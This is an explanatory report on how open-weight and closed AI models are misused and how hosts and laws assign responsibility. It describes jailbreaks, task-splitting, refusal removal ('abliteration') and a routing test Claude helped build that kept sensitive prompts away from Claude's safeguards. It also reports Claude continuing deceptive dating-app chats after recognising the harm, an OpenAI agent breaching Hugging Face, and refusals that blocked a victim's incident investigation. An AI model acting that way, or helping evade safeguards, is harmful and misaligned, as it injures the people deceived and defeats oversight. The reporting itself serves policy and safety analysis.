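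The excuse that someone else would release a similar model anyway is weakest for whoever publishes first, and Z.ai was first at this level of hacking ability. If it had withheld GLM-5.3, an offender who wanted a private copy would have had to use something like Kimi K3, which was much worse at building exploits. About ten weeks later, Moonshot published a possible replacement, K3.1 Pro. It did far better than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own test of exploiting flaws, but the companies used different tests, so it may not fully match GLM-5.3. Withholding GLM-5.3 until then would have meant a delay about five times as long as the one Z.ai chose.

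The argument can also become self-fulfilling. A company that expects its rivals to publish has a reason to publish first, which then gives its rivals a reason to publish too. Saxe, for example, wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models because they are losing that market to China. Other developers can also release their own models sooner by building on the published weights or training on the model's answers. Each release lowers the marginal risk of the next one.

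Developers may also copy each other's restraint. Baptista and Chen note that Z.ai's plan to widen access gradually echoed the language of Project Glasswing. Z.ai, which presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models, had copied at least part of Anthropic's approach within about four months.

### Whether openness helps defenders

A delay is useful only if it helps defenders more than attackers. Saxe thinks restrictions help attackers more. Defenders can use a capable model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and Saxe sees several reasons why defenders should benefit more from such models. Defenders are far more numerous, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before releasing it. They also have more to gain, since a skilled team of attackers can already get into any organisation without AI.

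This is mostly an argument for giving many people access to closed models, which developers can monitor. Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying on these models because they can be monitored. In an earlier post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe explains that an attacker who uses a closed model leaves a record of methods and targets that defenders may later obtain. GLM-5.2 is a capable model with open weights, so an attacker can run it privately on eight specialised chips and leave no such record. Saxe also expected criminals to start selling one another access to such models.

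Saxe accepts that stronger American open-weight models would help attackers too. The case for publishing them depends on the danger that Western companies could come to rely on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. Someone who thinks this danger is small, or manageable in other ways, could agree with everything Saxe writes about defenders and still want to keep the most capable weights closed.

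Hugging Face provides the best example of an open-weight model helping a defender. In July 2026 the company said that an OpenAI agent had broken into its systems. Axios reports that safeguards on the leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. An attacker and a victim can ask much the same questions about an attack, so a refusal can stop both. Closed developers can reduce this problem by giving verified defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But a company that discovers a break-in needs help immediately and may not have registered for this access beforehand.

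In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company hosts open-weight models, so it benefits from this view. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls the claim overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

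Fixes can even help attackers for a while, as the Firefox experiments with GLM-5.3 showed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users the "patch gap". If AI helps defenders find and fix more flaws, they will also publish more fixes that give attackers clues. Software makers could close the gap by delivering each fix as soon as they publish it, but people who put off installing updates would still be exposed.

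## Which models are misused in practice

Tests measure what an offender could do with a model but not which models offenders choose. Evidence of their choices comes from companies' reports about accounts they banned, researchers who trace published images and articles back to a tool, and criminals' own advertisements. Offenders use both closed and open-weight models, often several at once. The developers' part in the misuse also varies widely. Some only built a generally useful ability or ran safeguards that failed, one offered a feature that made the abuse easy, and others published weights that somebody else altered.

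### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases concern scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. These scientists all reached Claude by getting around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
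|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later helped to edit the written results | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped for weeks with planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses disable the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
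| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to optimise them | Helped to develop both | Blocked little of it |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and the progress reports | Blocked little of it |

Anthropic doesn't know what the scientists intended. It writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and withholds their names, institutions and countries. The same experiment can help somebody develop a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Some details worried the investigators, such as a grant application that seemed to come from civilians but planned the work at a military institute. In another case, a researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of toxins vague in reports to the programme's funders. Someone in a weapons programme might be this secretive, but so might a scientist in a state laboratory who has been told to be discreet. Anthropic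 adds that the scientists themselves may not know the purpose of their work, as was true of most of the thousands who worked for the Soviet programme Biopreparat.

Press accounts made the cases sound more definite. Volz wrote of "several potential plots" in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The New York Times), but also explained that Anthropic couldn't determine the purpose. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) is only partly right. Anthropic eventually closed the accounts, but its filters had let most or all of the work through in three of the five cases.

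Anthropic's filter did not stop the work on venoms and toxins because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from getting help with known weapons capable of catastrophe. These researchers were experts working on new compounds that might become painkillers, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a lot of medical research. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. That conclusion suits a company that sells closed models, but it follows fairly directly from the cases.

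The chikungunya case shows how little a refusal can achieve when other models are available. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its developer had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The developer then wrote a test of the platform that failed if any sensitive prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't name the more permissive models, so its account leaves unclear whether they were open-weight.

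Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got limited, mostly clerical help because the filters on its better models left only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 available for the work. If that is right, the safeguards reduced the harm without stopping the user. Outsiders can't check the estimate. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science.

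### Espionage, extortion and fake dating apps

The developer's contribution is clearer in Anthropic's cyber cases, where the purpose is not in doubt. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used Claude to build its tools, run phishing campaigns and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection.

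Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Some didn't need their own accounts because they stole a victim's *API keys*, the passwords that let its software use an AI model. They used one of the keys to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. Such traffic initially looks to the developer like a legitimate customer's.

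Anthropic trained Claude to be good at programming, and its safeguards failed often enough for malicious users to get help. An Iranian user who asked for openly malicious software was refused nine times out of ten, but had more success after splitting the work into small requests that each looked like ordinary web development. Weapons engineers in Yemen also got help by hiding the purpose of their guidance software and spreading the work over many sessions, though safeguards blocked many of their requests. All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable and more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models. This is some evidence that stronger safeguards help, though Anthropic can report only the activity it found.

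A model may see no reason to refuse when it is being misused. For example, a Chinese app studio ran a network of more than 20 dating apps that claimed every profile belonged to a real person. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 characters played by Claude, which talked to at least 25,000 people in total. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a conversation showed that the customer had been deceived or was paying for it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued the conversation.

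This operation used two models besides Claude. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people whom the studio had hired to do live video calls, and a small model from another developer suggested replies for them. The other model made the profile pictures.

### Influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, the first time it had reported campaigns it considered high-impact.

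The severity ratings describe the campaigns as a whole, and ChatGPT's part in them was modest. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America that studied the Indian diaspora there. The centre hired local people, who apparently didn't know who they were working for and did most of its published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to help produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings meant to damage Ukraine's reputation, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts mostly used the chatbot to write reports to their superiors.

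The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States to small and midsize publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. ChatGPT polished the articles and wrote the pitches. It also wrote batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Editors' decisions to publish the articles probably helped the campaign more than the generated comments did.

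OpenAI remarked that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Its models contributed the ability to write fluently in several languages, which no developer could remove from a chatbot and still sell the product. OpenAI also banned users in Russia, but the operators got around the ban by connecting through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location.

Refusals sometimes hinder influence campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked for help editing status reports, which revealed a much larger effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cites a Chinese influence operator as an example of someone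 who used more than one AI model. A few months earlier, Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) had reported the same pattern, with operators typically planning their schemes with ChatGPT and then carrying them out with other models. In such cases, the developer of a closed model may see only the planning.

### Grok's sexualised images

The developer contributed much more in the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok is built into the social network X, where users can prompt it by mentioning it in a public reply. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any image on the site with Grok without asking the person who posted it. Users found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok then posted the result, often directly below the original, where she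 and her followers could see it.

xAI's terms prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but the product enforced this badly. The company had also marketed Grok as more permissive than its rivals, and its image generator had included a "spicy" mode since the previous summer.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. Only about 100 images in the sample appeared to show children, so chance alone could make that estimate wrong by about a fifth in either direction. The group didn't examine users' requests, so its count may include invented people and adults who had asked for pictures of themselves. The New York Times used a narrower definition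 and a slightly shorter period, and estimated that 1.8 million out of 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women.

On 9 January, X allowed only paying subscribers to make images through public replies, although people could still use Grok's separate app for free. Five days later, after governments had opened investigations, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. When Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it was no longer flooding X with such images, but it still complied with most of their private requests, even when they told it that the person had not agreed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's chatbot refused similar requests.

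Rival companies' models could also edit photographs, so ability doesn't explain the difference in abuse. xAI had chosen to let Grok edit strangers' pictures and publish the results, with weak filters. The abuse on X fell once xAI changed the product, but the developer of an open-weight image model couldn't have changed copies people had already downloaded.

### Abuse imagery from private machines

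Most of what is known about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed. In 2025 its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024. They placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law. The true number of videos is certainly higher, because the count includes only those the analysts saw and assessed.

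The numbers alone don't identify the models, because a finished video rarely shows which software made it and the charity's task is to establish whether it is illegal. Its evidence about tools comes mainly from the forums where offenders share the material. When it investigated one dark-web forum in 2023, it found that over 20,000 AI-generated images had been posted in a single month and that users discussed freely downloadable image models. By 2025, forum users were describing how they had further trained a free video model on recordings of real abuse. The most realistic videos depicted real victims, sometimes years after the original crime.

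Open-weight developers supplied the general ability to draw or animate realistic people, and they barely filtered the training data for the early image generators. The offenders, who work privately on their own machines, added the rest of what they needed. By contrast, the makers of the nearly 35,000 image variants of identifiable people advertised their work on public websites.

Closed products also appear in this record. In January 2026 the Foundation reported sexualised images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. One user had then used a different company's AI tool to turn an image into a far more severe video. An offender who combines tools this way can get past the limits of either one, and it is hard to say which developer's safeguard should have stopped the crime.

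### CopyCop's change of models

CopyCop is a Russian influence network that publishes invented stories on websites disguised as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. The security company Recorded Future has followed it since 2024. That year, the company found instructions to a language model left in some of the articles and judged that the network was probably using OpenAI's models.

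Recorded Future reported that by September 2025 the CopyCop network had switched to running its own language models, based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 and altered so that they no longer refused requests. The network had also added at least 200 websites since March, aimed at readers in the United States, France, Canada and elsewhere. Recorded Future linked the network to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Moscow, and to Russian military intelligence.

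Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests and released the weights. Other people then removed that training and shared the modified models. Llama added little to what CopyCop could write, because every other developer's language models could also produce a plausible news article, including OpenAI's, which the network had apparently used before. But Meta couldn't cut off the network's access to Llama, and this probably matters more to a long-running operation than slightly better prose. OpenAI, by contrast, could catch the campaigns of October 2026 because their operators kept coming back to ChatGPT.

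### Criminal chatbots and what runs them

Since 2023, criminals have sold chatbots that supposedly have no rules, under names like WormGPT and FraudGPT. Sellers usually say the chatbots were built specially for crime. Buyers have little way of checking this, and researchers who have examined them have mostly found well-known models under new names.

| Chatbot | What it ran on | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
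| The original WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J, according to its seller | Open-weight |
| A WormGPT variant found in 2025 | Grok | Closed |
| Another variant found in 2025 | Mixtral, from the French company Mistral | Open-weight |
| Xanthorox | Several commercial products, including Google's Gemini | Closed, at least in part |

GPT-J is the same model that Kilcher had trained on 4chan posts a year earlier. The security company Cato Networks identified the two later WormGPT variants by getting them to reveal their hidden instructions. The seller of the Grok variant had simply connected a chat service to xAI's interface and told the model to ignore its usual restrictions. Google exposed Xanthorox in early 2026. Some of its users' requests were going to Google, although the seller had advertised a private, purpose-built system, which would have appealed to criminals worried about being watched.

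A broader survey, *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), found the same mixture of closed and open-weight models. It examined 212 malicious services that criminals had built on eight language models, and collected 182 prompts that sellers used to get around the safeguards of public models. Sellers of such services often provide little more than a working jailbreak and a way to pay.

When a criminal chatbot runs on a closed model, the developer has provided both the model's capabilities and a safeguard that failed, but can still shut the chatbot down by fixing the weakness or cancelling the account. GPT-J, a base model, had no safeguards. Mixtral is an intermediate case because its weights are public but several companies also sell access to it, so a chatbot that uses it may not be running on the criminal's own computer.

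Stronger open-weight models may put some of these sellers out of business. In June 2026, Axios quoted Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon, who said attackers could now download GLM-5.2 and make their own version of what they used to buy. Jason Baker of GuidePoint, another security firm, had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get around the model's restrictions. These discussions are evidence of interest but don't establish that anyone carried out an attack. Baker also thought much of the AI-made malware in circulation wasn't very good, because few criminals had the skill to use the models well.

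### The cyber incidents of October 2026

In an essay published on 6 October, over a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Lambert argued that the wave of serious attacks many people had expected from the model had not come. Lambert also wrote that if Anthropic's Mythos Preview had leaked in April, there would have been more cyber incidents, but that this would have been "an acceleration" of existing trends and not a fundamental change in risk.

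Within about two weeks, researchers and companies had disclosed a series of critical software flaws, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code. People began to call the month "Black October". Late that month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

On 25 October, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) asked whether the two of them had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity. In a written answer on 30 October, Lambert mostly defended the first essay but gave more credit to people who had predicted an unstable period without predicting a catastrophe. Lambert also looked back at April, when the podcaster Rob Wiblin had warned of "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos,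 and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had expected chaos. Lambert thought the chaos so far had been confined to people who run large digital products, who were working very hard to fix things. Reports that emergency response teams were strained seemed to Lambert like a sign that the system was working.

As far as the public record shows, nobody has tied any of the October incidents to an open-weight model. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) open with a long list of that autumn's troubles, including a loss of $6.34 billion at Binance and breaches at the password manager 1Password and several AI companies. They are very worried about AI and security, but their list doesn't name a model behind any of the breaches. Some entries weren't attacks, such as the router upgrade that stopped American air traffic.

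The timing of the October incidents doesn't show that GLM-5.3, which appeared in late August, was used in them. The people who find and report flaws are often defenders, and hundreds of security teams had spent the summer searching for flaws with closed models, so the disclosures could largely be the result of their work. Cryptocurrency exchanges also lost enormous sums to hackers long before any of these models existed. To tie an attack to a particular model, investigators would need something like the attacker's computer, a record of requests, or malware that contains instructions to the model. Without such evidence, both open-weight and closed models remain possible causes of some of the October incidents.

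The same lack of attribution weakens Lambert's first essay. Little public evidence of attacks after five or six weeks doesn't mean there were few attacks. Anthropic's September report described activity from as far back as December, even though Anthropic had its own records to work from. Investigators who have only a victim's damaged network would usually need longer, and may never find out which model the attacker used.

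Another problem with the essay's claim about April is that defenders had already spent months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws by the time offenders could download GLM-5.3. A quiet September may therefore show that the head start was useful, but it can't show what would have happened if criminals had got the model in April, before most of that work began. Wiblin was warning about that situation, so neither the quiet weeks nor the noisy ones have tested the warning.

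### Why closed models fill the record

Several developers of closed models publish the misuse they find, but nobody can do the same for private copies of open-weight models. Published reports could therefore understate how much misuse involves open-weight models.

| Model used | Campaigns | Chance that someone detects each one | Campaigns on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Private copy of an open-weight model | 60 | 5% | 3 |

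Closed models would make up 87% of recorded campaigns (20 of 23), even though offenders had used them in only 40% of all campaigns. Because the real detection rates are unknown, nobody can work out the true shares from the record. It would also be wrong to assume that there is a lot of hidden open-weight misuse just because nobody can see it.

The distortion differs by type of harm. People who make images or fake newspapers on a private machine usually want others to see them, so researchers can find the result and sometimes identify the tool. Using a private model to look for software flaws or plan an experiment leaves no public trace before an attack, and perhaps no evidence of AI use afterwards. This may be one reason the known open-weight cases mostly involve images and propaganda, while the records of espionage and sensitive biology come from developers of closed models.

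Closed developers also miss some of the misuse of their own models. The operators of the chikungunya platform sent their traffic through a service that deletes requests instead of storing them, and resellers mix many customers' requests in one account. The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel and "aren't typical misuse", so counting them wouldn't show how common any kind of misuse is. A company may also report a lot of misuse because its investigators are good at finding it, rather than because its models are misused more often.

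A single diligent reporter can greatly change the number of reports about abuse imagery. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, received more than a million that involved AI in 2025. The great majority came from Amazon, which had searched the data it was collecting for training and reported what it found. Most of the reports were therefore about existing material in a data set, and provide very little evidence of what people were making with AI.

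Developers of closed models occasionally learn what runs on private machines. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences, with targets in Taiwan, had connected it to a model on an internal network. In Mali, a single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant, built the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses a local language model on the client's side to write a file on any phone number, without the court order that Malian law requires. Anthropic banned the subscriber, which ended Claude's help with design and programming, but it could not stop the platform. Anthropic doesn't name the local model, but it is very likely open-weight, since it can be installed on a user's own machines. If the consultant had also used such a model to write the code, Anthropic would not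 have known the platform existed.

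## How laws and hosting rules divide responsibility

When someone commits a crime with an altered open-weight model, at least four parties have played a part: the company that trained the model, the person who removed its refusals, the website that hosts the altered version, and the user. The user's guilt is rarely in doubt. Some rules for the other three depend on what a person intended, others on what a company could foresee or control, and others on how much computing power was used to train the model.

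### What Hugging Face allows

A host can stop offering a model for download, though it can't delete the copies people already have. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore treats hosting sites as one of the main places where anyone can still control access after a release.

WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that had been edited so that they no longer refuse requests, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July, using a wider set of labels. Both counts depend on how uploaders describe their files, so they miss unlabelled models and probably include many versions of the same model.

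The number has grown partly because free software now automates the work. According to an alert from the law firm Akerman, the maker of one such tool reports that people have used it to produce over 3,500 altered models. These have been downloaded 13 million times in total, by the maker's count, though one person can account for many downloads.

Hugging Face's policy doesn't ban altered models as such. According to ConductAtlas' record of the company's terms, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, it prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model without refusals will help with an attack, but it will also answer a nurse's question about a fatal dose. Whether somebody designed it for attacks depends on their purpose, which the host mostly has to judge from the uploader's description.

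In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader's other altered models were still available in November, as were models that other people had advertised for attacks. The creators of one claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. If enforcement relied on descriptions, uploaders could evade it even if it were consistent, by deleting the word "offensive" and distributing the same weights.

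Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, the code-sharing site GitHub looks beyond a project's description to how it is configured and marketed, which sites it links to, and what help its maintainers give users. This makes a bad purpose harder to hide, but the policy covers only AI tools for child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda and sexual images of people who haven't consented.

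People who study or make altered models disagree about whether hosts should offer them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such a collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone the result. George Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against the attacks he is worried about, called the models "certainly problematic".

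Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the removal tools, says that removing refusals turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. Weidmann told NPR that criminals use AI because it is a tool, and objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable for everyone. Weidmann believes power structures will be locked in forever if only the powerful have unrestricted models. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction is the scientific basis for these tools, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

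Woodward's distinction matters most for large models. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs about $1,200 and takes some skill, but anyone who downloads a hosted copy needs neither the money nor the skill. For a small model, the work takes minutes on an ordinary laptop, so a ban on hosting would prevent less misuse. Weidmann's argument about power is a better defence of people's freedom to alter a model than of a company's decision to distribute the result. Altered models do have honest uses, however. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests models for safety, mentions cybersecurity research, and police could use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. A host could serve these users by checking who they are before giving them the file, instead of only asking them to accept a set of conditions.

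Hugging Face has also hosted models made explicitly to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of its own policy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of them. Civitai, another host, deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after it changed its rules in May 2025, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found copies of thousands of them on Hugging Face. A ban on one site therefore achieves much less if another site accepts the deleted models.

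Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has pushed Hugging Face towards a stricter rule for uploaders. eSafety calls hosts "gatekeepers" and compares them to app stores. It warned Hugging Face that Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make child abuse material, including images of real children. Hugging Face then changed its terms. According to the wording ConductAtlas recorded in August 2026, uploaders must now take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that anyone could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce this when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't.

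An uploader with no bad purpose still breaks this rule by ignoring what other people are likely to do with the model. But the rule doesn't cover fraud or hacking, for which Hugging Face still looks mainly at what the uploader designed the model to do.

### The European Union's test of size

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its *provider*, normally the company that developed it and first made it available in the EU under its own name. Offering a download in the EU counts as making the model available, so the rules also apply to American and Chinese developers that do so. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, which summarises its guidelines on these rules, describes an exemption for open-source models that covers only some duties.

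| Type of model | Documentation for authorities and for companies that build on it | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Testing for and reducing systemic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary closed model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary open-source model | No | Yes | No |
| Model with systemic risk, open or closed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely, and the developer can't charge for it. Some open-weight models won't qualify because their licences are too restrictive.

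A model has *systemic risk* if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate an equally capable model trained with less computation. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The same duties apply to open-weight developers, although they can report only the incidents they learn about.

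A person who later alters a model usually has none of these duties. Under the guidelines, that person becomes a provider only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Even then, they only have to document the changes and the new training data.

Removing refusals takes far less computing than that threshold. A given model needs roughly the same amount of computing for each token it trains on, so token counts give a good estimate of the difference. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need to train it on about 5 trillion more to become a provider. Training on a hundred harmful examples of 500 tokens each would use 50,000 tokens, one hundred-millionth of that amount. Suppressing the refusal direction requires even less computing because it involves no further training.

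The threshold rightly spares a school that adapts a model for its pupils from having to document the whole model as if it had built it. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change adds to the danger. *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers edited GLM-5.3 and cut its scores on three public tests of refusal from about 90% to between 2% and 12%, without significantly reducing its abilities.

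The guidelines may leave the Commission some room to treat such a person as a provider. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does once the change reaches the one-third threshold. Someone could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so for now a person who removes refusals can expect to stay outside these rules.

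The original developer's duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks that stem from other people's use of the model, and a developer who publishes weights in 2026 can hardly claim it didn't expect somebody to remove the refusals. The law therefore gives a large developer a reason to test its model without refusals before release, but doesn't make it automatically responsible for whatever the altered copies do.

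The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict access to them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office still prefers to settle problems in technical discussions with companies, but CADE expects it to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough (*European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

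The European Commission's strongest power over AI models, recalling them, works best on closed models. In September, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could withdraw a closed model from every European user in an afternoon. Recalling an open-weight model would only prevent new downloads.

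Developers who released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to the Llama 3 models that CopyCop altered for its fake newspapers.

### Laws against tools built for abuse

Some laws target a tool based on its intended purpose, regardless of its size. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI image generator designed to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The images were already illegal. Under the new offence, the police could also act against someone who had trained such a model but had not yet made an image with it, or had deleted the images.

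The word "adapt" places responsibility on the person who modifies a model, whom the AI Act mostly does not regulate. A company that publishes a general image model hasn't made it for abuse, even if it should have filtered the training data better. Someone who trains that model further on recordings of abuse has adapted it for abuse, and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy has a tool with no other purpose.

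A strict ban on making abuse images can also discourage safety testing, because a developer may break the law if a general model produces such images during a test. In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception for authorised testers, including AI companies and child protection charities.

Britain has had similar laws for fraud and hacking for years. Under the Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime to make or supply something, including a computer program or data, knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. The Computer Misuse Act has a comparable offence for hacking tools. It also applies to someone who supplies a tool believing that it is likely to be used for hacking, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the supplier wanted an attack. An uploader who advertises a model for hacking takes a much greater legal risk under this law than under the AI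 Act.

Governments have also acted against nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits AI systems that generate child abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Under the AI Act, a system is a finished product such as an app, so the ban should be easier to apply to a nudification website than to a file of weights that people run at home.

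Australia got results earlier with its existing safety codes. In one case, a British company withdrew three nudification services from Australia after a warning from eSafety. The services had received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. The company had advertised undressing "any girl" and offered options for "schoolgirl" images, so its purpose was easy to establish. In May 2026 the regulator ordered another service to keep children from using it, under codes that had taken effect in March (eSafety, 2026). That order aims to protect children as users rather than the people in the photographs.

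American federal law mainly regulates the images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act doesn't require anyone to remove a model used to make the fakes.

Grok didn't fit laws against purpose-built tools very well, because xAI had built a general chatbot and put it inside a social network. Regulators mostly turned to laws about online services instead:

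- Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act.
- California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in the same week.
- The European Commission opened proceedings against X later that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
- Australia's regulator opened an investigation into whether xAI had complied with its safety standard for internet services, as eSafety (2026) records, in addition to one into X that it had begun in 2025.

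These laws apply because X and xAI control a service that people use, so investigators don't have to prove that either company wanted the images. But Ofcom said it couldn't investigate how people made images in the separate Grok app, because the British act covers chatbots only in certain circumstances. The person who asks for the image also commits a crime in England and Wales, where creating or requesting intimate images of an adult without consent has been an offence since February 2026.

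### California's rule for modified copies

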